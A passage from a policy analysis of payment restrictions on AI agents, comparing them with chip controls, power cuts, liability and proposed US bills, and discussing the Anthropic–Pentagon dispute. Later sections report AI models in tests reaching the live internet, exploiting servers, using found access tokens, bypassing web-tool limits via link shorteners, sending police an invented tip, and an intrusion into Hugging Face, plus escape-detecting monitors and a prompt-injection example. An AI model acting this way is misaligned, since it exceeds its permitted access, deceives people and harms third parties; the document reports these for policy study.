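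President Trump's August 2025 executive order on fair banking addresses banks' reasons for refusing customers more than their procedures. It directs regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks, and to look for banks that dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. It also calls on banks to base such decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk. Lenders that work with the federal Small Business Administration must try to find and reinstate customers they wrongly refused. The order does not give customers a hearing or set a deadline for banks to answer them. It would help a company whose bank disliked its lawful AI business more than a customer whose bank blocked every outside AI agent.

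Days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian officials asked the organisation that coordinates internet addresses to disconnect Russian websites, but it refused. In March, a group of internet specialists and politicians published an open letter that opposed cutting off a whole population, partly because ordinary Russians would lose access to independent news. The letter proposed instead that a small body, open to different parts of the internet community, publish lists of addresses belonging to military and propaganda agencies. Each network could then decide whether to block them.

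Making the use of a blocklist voluntary is a safeguard, because network operators can ignore a list they no longer trust. This works less well for payments, because if the two big card networks adopted a shared list of banned agents, most shops would have no practical way to opt out. A list also needs a way to correct mistakes, since an address or a token can pass to somebody new.

Chavez wants the United States to adopt rules for cutting allies off from American technology. They would apply only to partners that keep their own security commitments, and would work as follows:

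- The government could act only on listed grounds, such as evading sanctions, stealing a model's weights or a serious security breach.
- It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would state which legal authority it was using, so that it could not pass off its decision as the provider's own.
- A faster track would exist for narrowly defined emergencies.
- A full cutoff would come only after milder steps, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision.
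- AI systems that support essential public services, such as health care, would keep running even then.
- An order aimed at a whole model would have to justify its breadth and take the narrowest workable form.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have failed several of these tests because it gave no time to fix the jailbreak and covered all foreign nationals at once. The government might still have called the situation an emergency, so these safeguards depend heavily on how narrowly the law defines that word.

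Chavez also worries that the limits would not last. Congress wrote the powers to cut off services into permanent laws, while a president can cancel a promise of restraint overnight. He calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint" and wants the limits to become law too. Physical limits are harder to reverse than promises. For example, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build its future satellites without that capability.

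A payment network could similarly build a system that can block a single agent but not all agents at once. This would prevent the most harmful misuse, but it would also leave the network unable to block all agents in a real emergency.

### What the Pentagon case says about review

In 2026, two American courts reviewed the same dispute and reached opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

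A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to block payments between other people. But in his announcement, Hegseth also told private firms to stop dealing with a company, much as the Treasury had done with Bank Mellat.

Anthropic won in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Several of the failures the order identified correspond to missing safeguards.

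In a four-page risk assessment, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government later stopped relying on the claim. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake beforehand, but it saw the reasoning only after it sued.

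The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. He wrote that none were reasonably available, but the court found no sign that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help.

The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a deal.

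The government conceded that no law supported the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Law firms had already warned clients about the ban's potentially far-reaching effects and suggested they reconsider their relationship with the company. An unlawful announcement can therefore cause overcompliance before a court reviews it.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The outcomes differed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Washington court decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

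They also had more sympathy for the Pentagon's practical concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being legally treated as a national security threat.

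The courts also disagreed about notice. The Washington majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon told Anthropic promptly afterwards and let it contest the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed the decision. The California judge refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. Her view is the safer one for a system of restrictions, because otherwise officials would have less reason to listen the more determined they were to act.

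Court review helped considerably in this case. A judge in California blocked the measures before her in late March, about a month after the announcement, and the lawsuit made the government's reasoning public. But in April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. The Pentagon later reconsidered its own designation and upheld it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

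Defence contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, despite the ruling in California, because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

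A law on restricting AI agents could avoid part of this problem by sending every challenge about the same facts to one reviewer, whichever power the authority used. Its definitions would matter just as much, because a reviewer can enforce a narrow list of grounds but can do little with a phrase as broad as "otherwise manipulate". Congress may yet narrow the Pentagon's powers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would forbid designating an American company for declining contract terms.

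### Repairing the damage and counting the mistakes

A right to challenge a freeze is of little use to somebody who can't pay a lawyer. Until recently, British defendants could not use assets restrained by a court to pay legal fees connected with the alleged offence. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *POCA Advisory Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now lets defendants pay reasonable fees from those assets, and predicts more challenges as a result. A business that sells only through AI agents might need a similar allowance if an authority suspended those agents.

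Restoration also has to reach everyone who acted on the original warning. If a bank tells a card network and three other banks that an agent is dangerous, it should have to tell the same four firms when it clears the agent. Otherwise, the owner has to find and persuade each of them separately.

Compensation for wrongful restrictions already exists in some places. Bank Mellat sued the British government after its victory and settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum. A British bank that delays a payment to check for fraud must cover any interest or late fees its customer incurs because of the delay. Canada's emergencies law requires the government to pay people reasonable compensation for losses caused by measures taken under it.

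Compensation can also improve decisions, but only if the firm pays for both wrongful holds and fraud it fails to stop. Suppose a bank's three-day hold costs a harmless agent's owner £60 and prevents a £5,000 loss if the agent is dangerous. If the bank is liable for both amounts, it should hold the payments whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.2 per cent. A bank that pays only for wrongful holds will let dangerous agents through, while one that pays only for fraud will block almost anything suspicious.

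Essential payments need protection from the first day of a restriction, because later compensation can't undo the harm of a missed dose of medicine. Since 2002, UN rules on frozen assets have allowed governments to release funds for food, rent, medical treatment and legal fees. For an AI agent, the exception could cover regular payments to people and firms that the owner had paid before the alarm was raised. If it instead covered any payment labelled "rent", a hijacked agent could send money to a fake landlord.

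An authority's published figures should include how many agents it restricted, for how long and on what grounds, and how many restrictions it reversed. The number of reversals alone is a poor measure of error, as Tether's blacklist illustrates.

A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate than the British complaint figures, which leave out people who never complained. If independent reviewers examined 200 randomly chosen restrictions and found 30 mistakes, the error rate would be about 15 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points. The result would still depend on the quality of the evidence in the files, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a mistake.

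### Acting fast without skipping the hearing

Courts work too slowly to supervise AI agents directly. Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory in the EU's highest court, and Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half. Even the California ruling for Anthropic took six months, although the court handled the case quickly. Blycha and colleagues complain that existing legal processes resolve questions about AI agents slowly and after the event.

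One way to make restrictions both fast and fair is to separate the power to impose them from the power to extend them. In the first stage, a bank, card network or regulator could immediately hold one agent's payments if it had evidence that a ground listed in law applied. It would tell the owner straight away, explain how to respond and let the owner keep making payments manually. The hold would end after 72 hours.

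In the second stage, anyone who wanted to extend the restriction would have to persuade an independent panel before the 72 hours ran out. The panel would hear from the owner and could replace the hold with something milder, such as a spending cap. A confirmed restriction might last 30 days, and the panel would need new evidence to renew it. Payments would resume if the panel did nothing.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent tries to spend £3,000 on rented computers at 2 a.m. on a Friday, and the bank holds the agent's payments. At 9 a.m., the owner explains that the computers are for a new project, and the bank releases the money. If the owner knows nothing about the purchase, she and the bank can cancel the agent's token together. The panel has to meet only if the bank doubts the owner's explanation.

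Britain already uses parts of this design. A bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent. If the agency does not answer within seven working days, the bank may treat that as consent. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, after which only a court can extend the block.

Regulators can act against whole firms in a similar way. The FCA (2026) ordered the payment company Euro Exchange Securities UK to stop its regulated services on 4 June 2026 because of serious concerns about financial crime. A court appointed interim managers and set a hearing for 11 June, when it could hear from the company and then either lift its order or put the company into special administration.

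The two-stage design would fail in several situations, the most likely being that the panel has too many cases. Suppose firms place 10,000 holds a month and ask to extend them all. Twenty panel members who each decide four cases a day, 21 days a month, can decide 1,680, which leaves 8,320 undecided. If 2 per cent of the agents are dangerous and the panel takes cases at random, about 166 dangerous agents will regain access without review when their holds expire. If undecided holds continued instead, about 8,154 harmless agents would stay blocked.

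The panel can cope only if firms resolve most holds themselves. If they resolved nine in ten by talking to the owner, the panel would get 1,000 cases and have time to spare. Charging firms a fee for each request to extend a hold would encourage them to resolve holds themselves, though it might also discourage them from pursuing a dangerous agent whose victims were not their own customers.

A second weakness is that the panel may approve whatever comes before it. Canada's House of Commons confirmed the 2022 emergency declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the UK Parliament approved the direction against Bank Mellat. Judges later found both unlawful. However, Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when judges in common-law countries review emergencies. A panel would be less deferential if it employed its own technical experts and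 heard from the owner as well as the bank.

Firms could also avoid the panel by letting a hold lapse and placing a new one the next morning. The law would have to forbid a second hold on the same evidence and count holds by different banks together if they relied on the same warning.

Three days can still be too long. A florist whose selling agent loses its account on 12 February will miss Valentine's Day. Publicity can do damage even faster, as the case of the Swiss bank MBaer suggests. First-stage holds should therefore stay confidential between the owner and the firms that have to enforce them.

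Automatic expiry could be dangerous with a truly hostile AI system, because the system would regain access too early if the panel met late, which is the mistake Gruetzemacher warns against. One compromise is to let the system return with a very low spending cap instead of full access. Another is to require the panel to meet immediately when an authority presents evidence of catastrophic danger, and to keep the hold in force until it has met.

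That duty would be manageable, because an order covering a whole class of agents gives the panel one case to decide instead of thousands, which takes far fewer people. A class-wide hold could reasonably require confirmation within 24 hours, since it does far more harm per hour than a hold on a single agent.

### Who should hold the power?

Denton suggests several possible holders of the power to stop payments, and each would be good at a different part of the job. The job should be divided so that whoever stops payments does not also decide whether stopping them was right. The Pentagon case is a strong argument for this. Michael assessed the risk from a company he was bargaining with, and the Pentagon then heard the first challenge to its own decision.

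Banks and card networks are the only candidates that can act within seconds, so they would have to place the first hold. They also have commercial reasons to exclude agents, as the banks' deposits showed in October 2026. Private control is a risk even without a government order. Chavez points out that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service on its own authority. A law could let payment firms hold a single agent's payments on listed grounds but leave orders covering a whole class of agents to a public body.

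An industry body could write the technical standards, including a common format for sending warnings to other firms and withdrawing them. But it would be a poor judge of disputes, because its members compete with some of the companies whose agents they would be judging.

A consumer regulator already knows how to handle complaints, compensation and published figures, but it is less likely to have staff who can tell whether an agent is trying to copy itself onto rented computers. It could look after owners' interests without deciding which AI systems are dangerous.

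Central banks have staff on duty for payment emergencies, and many are independent of ministers. They focus on financial stability, which a single AI agent seldom threatens, even if it is dangerous in other ways. If a central bank decided which AI companies could take part in the economy, governments would have a new reason to put pressure on it, including over interest rates. Central banks are best suited to act when many agents threaten the payment system or financial markets at once.

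A new authority could combine expertise in AI and payments, and see patterns that no single bank can see. But it would take years to build, and if restriction were its main tool, it might measure its success by how many restrictions it imposed. It would need oversight from a separate panel with its own budget and members whom ministers could not easily dismiss.

The most workable division seems to be for firms to impose brief individual holds and a public authority to issue class-wide orders, with an independent panel confirming both. An ombudsman would handle compensation, and the central bank would have emergency powers only where financial stability was at stake. These bodies would have to cooperate quickly, and they might disagree about which of them should handle a case. But a government that wanted to punish an AI company for criticizing it would have to persuade more than one of them.

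Private refusals are the largest gap in this arrangement. A bank that wants to avoid the panel can state in its terms that it does not accept outside agents, so it never has to justify an individual hold. Legislators could require banks to admit agents that meet a public standard and to give reasons when they refuse one. Banks would object that they are entitled to choose how customers use their systems and should not have to cover losses from software they did not build. This objection is reasonable until the law settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

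## How do payment restrictions compare with other ways of governing AI?

A bank sees an AI agent's purchase only after a manufacturer has made the chips, a cloud company has rented them out, a developer has trained a model and somebody has built an agent on it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides this sequence into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. Payment networks fit best in the sixth, alongside the marketplaces and gig-work sites that Curl and Rozenshtein call "the last major chokepoint" before harm occurs.

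They argue that tools that act earlier are generally less precise. A chip maker cannot know whether a buyer will use a chip for medical research or for hacking, whereas a shop knows what it is selling. But acting late requires somebody to monitor individual uses and leaves less time to prevent harm.

The table gives rough ratings for ten tools. "Losses" means those that the restriction itself causes.

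| Tool | What it acts on | Speed | Precision | Can access return? | Can losses be made good? | What it misses | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment restriction | Spending and income | Seconds to days | High if the agent is identifiable | Quickly | Partly | Harm that costs nothing | Excluding rivals or critics |
| Account ban by the developer | One user of a model | Minutes | High | Quickly | Partly | Downloaded models | Private rules without appeal |
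| Model withdrawal | Everyone using a model | Hours | Low | Quickly | Partly | Copies held elsewhere | Political pressure on a company |
| Network limit | What an agent can reach | Seconds to hours | Medium | Quickly | Mostly, in tests | Agents on other networks | Censorship |
| Chip controls | Mainly training | Months to years | Low | Slowly | Poorly | Models that already exist | Favouring one country's firms |
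| Cloud account closure | Rented computers | Minutes to days | Medium | Quickly | Partly | Private machines | Spying on customers |
| Power cut | A whole site | Minutes to hours | Very low | Quickly | Partly | Sites with generators | Punishing a company |
| Liability | Harm already done | Years | High | Removes none | Not applicable | Firms that cannot pay | Weak lawsuits |
| Reporting and audits | A developer's practices | Days to a year | Medium | Removes none | Not applicable | Small developers | Leaked secrets |
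| Government block | One model | Days to months | Low | Depends on officials | Partly | Foreign and downloaded models | Favouritism |

### Chips and cloud computing

Chip controls are slow and imprecise, but unlike any payment restriction, they can stop people from building a dangerous model in the first place. Chips have to exchange data constantly during training, so Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between them to prevent anyone from joining enough chips together for a very large training run. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky run before it can start.

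*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines similar ideas into a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would cap the number of calculations used to train any one model. Tamper-proof chips would enforce the cap and need a licence to run, a registry would record where chips go, and sellers would check who was buying them. One possible cap is 10^25 calculations, which a cluster performing 10^20 a second would reach in about 28 hours.

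A fixed cap on training calculations becomes less useful as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. If the number needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations today would take an eighth as many in three years, well under the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore let regulators lower the cap quickly, guided by tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing power.

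Much of the technology for other ways of governing AI is not ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate 35 measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting what a data centre runs. But there are no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use.

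Barnett and colleagues also distinguish training from inference, which means running an already trained model. A cap on training would not affect agents that are already making purchases. To stop those agents, an authority would have to control the computers they run on.

The table lists the losses from chip controls as hard to make good because, although a government can approve sales again in a day, buyers may already have changed their plans. Curl and Rozenshtein note that chip controls encourage other countries to invest in alternatives, and suggest that the efficiency of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek may be an unintended result. They also cite experts who consider fears about rival chip industries overblown.

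Barnett and colleagues argue for early action because controlling a dangerous model after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. Their argument is a good reason to control the training of models that might escape human control, but a weak reason to restrict chips to stop shopping agents from buying too much. Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls on computing only for risks that justify acting in advance, and exempting small-scale computing.

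Cloud companies can be more precise, since a provider can close one customer's account within minutes while everyone else's programs keep running. The provider knows who pays the bill and how much computing power they use, but often not what an agent is doing with it. It can't cut off an agent that runs on its owner's machines, though a bank might still be able to stop that agent's purchases.

### Electricity

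An electricity supplier needs to know even less about an AI system, because it can stop everything in a building at once. Grid operators already cut power in emergencies. In February 2021, the Texas operator cut about 10,500 megawatts of demand to protect the grid during a winter storm. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, supplies cryptocurrency miners on terms that let it cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak. It must give two hours' notice and can impose these cuts for up to 300 hours a year.

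A government could put similar terms into the grid connection agreements of large AI data centres. It could also require operators to disclose what each site runs before it is connected, so that officials would know in an emergency which sites also serve hospitals or banks. Cutting power to a site without that information might do more harm than the AI system would.

A power cut that requires two hours' notice is too slow to stop a fast attack, and a site with its own generators could keep running without the grid. Power cuts make the most sense against a system that has taken over the software people would normally use to stop it, because an engineer can open a circuit breaker by hand.

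### Account bans and withdrawn models

A developer that runs its own model can read the user's instructions and follow the agent's actions, while a bank sees only an amount, a seller and perhaps a spending limit. If a user asks for help with fraud, the developer can therefore ban them before any money moves. But unless the developer checks identities well, the person can return under another name, as they might after a bank closes their account.

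Withdrawing the whole model avoids that problem but cuts off every user, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Neither measure works on a model whose weights anybody can download, because copies keep running after the developer closes its own service. A card network could still block purchases by agents built on such a model if it could recognise them.

### Network limits

A developer can also restrict which computers a running model can reach. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that its Claude models had reached the real internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incident dated from April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months.

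In October, Anthropic extended its cutoff of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of the cases that led to this. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and Anthropic discovered this more than two months later.

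In two other cases, a Claude model found access tokens on public websites and used them to query government data that normally costs money. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the model made no payment.

The cutoff will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. New blocking tools stopped every known case when the company tested them, but it built the tools after learning of those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

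This restriction was unusually easy to reverse. Anthropic limited its own tests, moving some offline and dropping others, so few outsiders lost anything. A company whose purchasing agent lost its internet connection would also lose orders. Offline testing may also miss ways a model behaves differently once it is online.

A narrower limit might let a café's agent reach only its two suppliers' websites, which would protect the café from most fake shops. But several Claude models used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools, so a developer cannot assume that a narrow limit will hold.

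### Liability and reporting

Liability makes somebody pay for harm after it happens, without taking away anyone's access. The prospect of paying gives developers a reason to prevent harm. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that victims must first bear the loss and then go through a slow, expensive legal process. If a faulty agent costs 100,000 people £20 each, the total loss is £2 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over £20. A bank that refunds disputed purchases would help those people far more.

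Legislators are trying to make liability claims easier to win. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers.

The certainty of a penalty may matter more than its size. A 1 per cent chance of paying £10 million and a 50 per cent chance of paying £200,000 have the same expected cost, £100,000. Research on crime that Curl and Rozenshtein cite suggests that the likelier penalty deters more. Liability therefore depends on whether somebody can show what an agent did, and payment records can help them do so.

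State laws also require developers to disclose information. Tam, in *United States*, a legal overview from November 2026, summarises the main ones:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.
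- **Illinois's SB 315** requires annual independent audits from 2028.

A report that arrives after 72 hours is too late to stop a payment. Regulators can still use such reports to learn which models repeatedly cause problems, whereas each bank sees only its own customers' problems. An audit might also find a weakness before anyone exploits it. However, these laws focus on the largest developers, and a small company's agent can still empty an account.

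### Bills that would let the government block a model

In early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for stopping a dangerous model, but none was law. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

| Proposal | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
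| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | In the House since July, with a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | In a House committee |

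The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the first three proposals. The act would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

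The grounds for using such a power also matter. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a high threshold, but officials would still have to decide what counts as imminent.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. As written, the bill might not cover that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured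 testing and the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Legislators have also disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would have done so. The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a weak federal law would do less damage to existing protections.

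Banks can change their own rules without waiting for Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees interest in both parties but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

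### A shopping agent that overspends

An office manager asks an agent to order a £60 box of paper. Because of a fault, the agent repeats the order every ten minutes overnight. After eight hours, it has placed 48 orders and spent £2,880.

A £200 spending cap would take effect first. It would allow three orders and block the fourth, leaving the office with £120 of unwanted paper that it may be able to return. The developer could also stop the agent if its monitoring detected the repeated orders, but the cap works even if nobody notices them. Liability rules would later determine who pays for the two extra boxes.

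None of the more drastic measures would help here. Withdrawing the model would interrupt every other office that uses it, and controls on chips would make AI more expensive without fixing the fault.

### A fraud ring with many agents

Criminals might use 500 agents to run 500 fake shops. If the agents rely on a model that a developer hosts, the developer may be the first to act, because it could notice hundreds of accounts with nearly identical instructions before any customer pays. The criminals could then switch to a downloaded model, which no developer can withdraw.

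In that case, a bank that receives the customers' money will probably take the first effective action. If the 500 shops share five bank accounts, closing those accounts stops all the card income. Closing the shops one at a time would take 500 decisions, and the agents could open replacements within minutes. The spam studies found that a new bank account takes much longer to arrange than a new website.

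A spending cap would do little here, because the ring makes its money by receiving payments. The bank has to watch incoming money and identify links between shops that look separate. It may close the account of a legitimate business that shares a payment processor with the ring.

Closing accounts would still leave the criminals free to start again. Police and prosecutors would have to find them, and payment records would help. Developers' reports could add evidence about how the agents worked, but would probably arrive after the first victims had lost their money.

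### A model that breaks into computers without spending

The developer's own monitoring should act first in this case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or gaining unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. If it misses an attempt, staff can cut the network connection and then stop the model.

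Neither safeguard was in place when Claude models attacked real companies during tests in 2026. The models ran without the monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Because the network limit was stated in an instruction but not enforced, the models could reach real websites, and one model attacked the same company's website in four runs.

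When the developer's controls fail, the victim may be the first to notice. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI took responsibility. When it disclosed the break-in, Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible, so it could not have asked the right company to shut the agent down and had to rely on its own defences. Because such defences work whoever the attacker is, Curl and Rozenshtein favour strengthening them where possible, for example by using AI to find and fix security flaws.

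Payment limits add almost no protection while the model is breaking in. They might help later if it tried to rent a server or hire somebody, and a refused payment could alert investigators who had missed the intrusion. But a model that steals access to computers doesn't need to rent them, so a lack of suspicious payments would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Why use several tools at once?

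When tools fail for different reasons, one can catch what another misses. If a developer, a cloud company and a bank each miss 20 per cent of dangerous agents, and their failures are unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent of those agents will get past all three. If all three miss the same agents, perhaps because each accepts the same stolen identity, 20 per cent will still get past. A second identity check therefore adds less protection than a check on something else, such as the agent's instructions or its use of computing power.

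Mistakes also add up. If each of three firms wrongly stops a different 1 per cent of harmless agents, together they will stop about 3 per cent. Capping an agent's spending after one warning, and suspending it only after a second warning from an independent source, would reduce wrongful suspensions.

Businesses that use agents can also set their own controls. Tam advises them to restrict what AI systems may do and keep a way to switch off autonomous functions. The owner of a purchasing agent usually knows better than a bank whether an order makes sense, but this knowledge helps only if the owner is honest and paying attention.

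### Could payment limits make developers careless?

A convenient control at the payment stage may reduce the pressure to build safer models. Suppose outsiders can use hidden text to trick a company's shopping agent, costing its users £5 million a year, and the flaw would cost £2 million to fix. If the company has to cover its users' losses, it has a clear reason to fix the flaw. If banks then introduce spending caps that cut the losses to £1 million a year, the company may put off the repair.

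That decision might be reasonable if shopping losses were the only danger. But an attacker could use the same flaw to make the agent send out private files, and the caps wouldn't prevent this because it involves no payment. They would have removed most of the visible harm without fixing the flaw.

Officials could become complacent too. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an "illusion of oversight". A register of a million well-behaved agents might look impressive while the dangerous ones stayed off it.

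No study has measured whether payment controls have this effect on AI developers. The federal proposals are a little reassuring, since their sponsors are still asking for tests and powers to block models. People make a similar argument about milder laws in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing, government power to block unsafe models and a possible waiting period before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

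Payment controls could also increase the pressure on developers, depending on how banks use them. If a bank offers higher spending limits to agents that have passed an independent security test, a developer can win customers by making its agent safer. Blanket refusals like those of October 2026 and uniform low caps offer no such incentive. Banks could also report repeated failures to the developer and a regulator, so that a purchase blocked by the cap still counts as evidence of a fault in the model.
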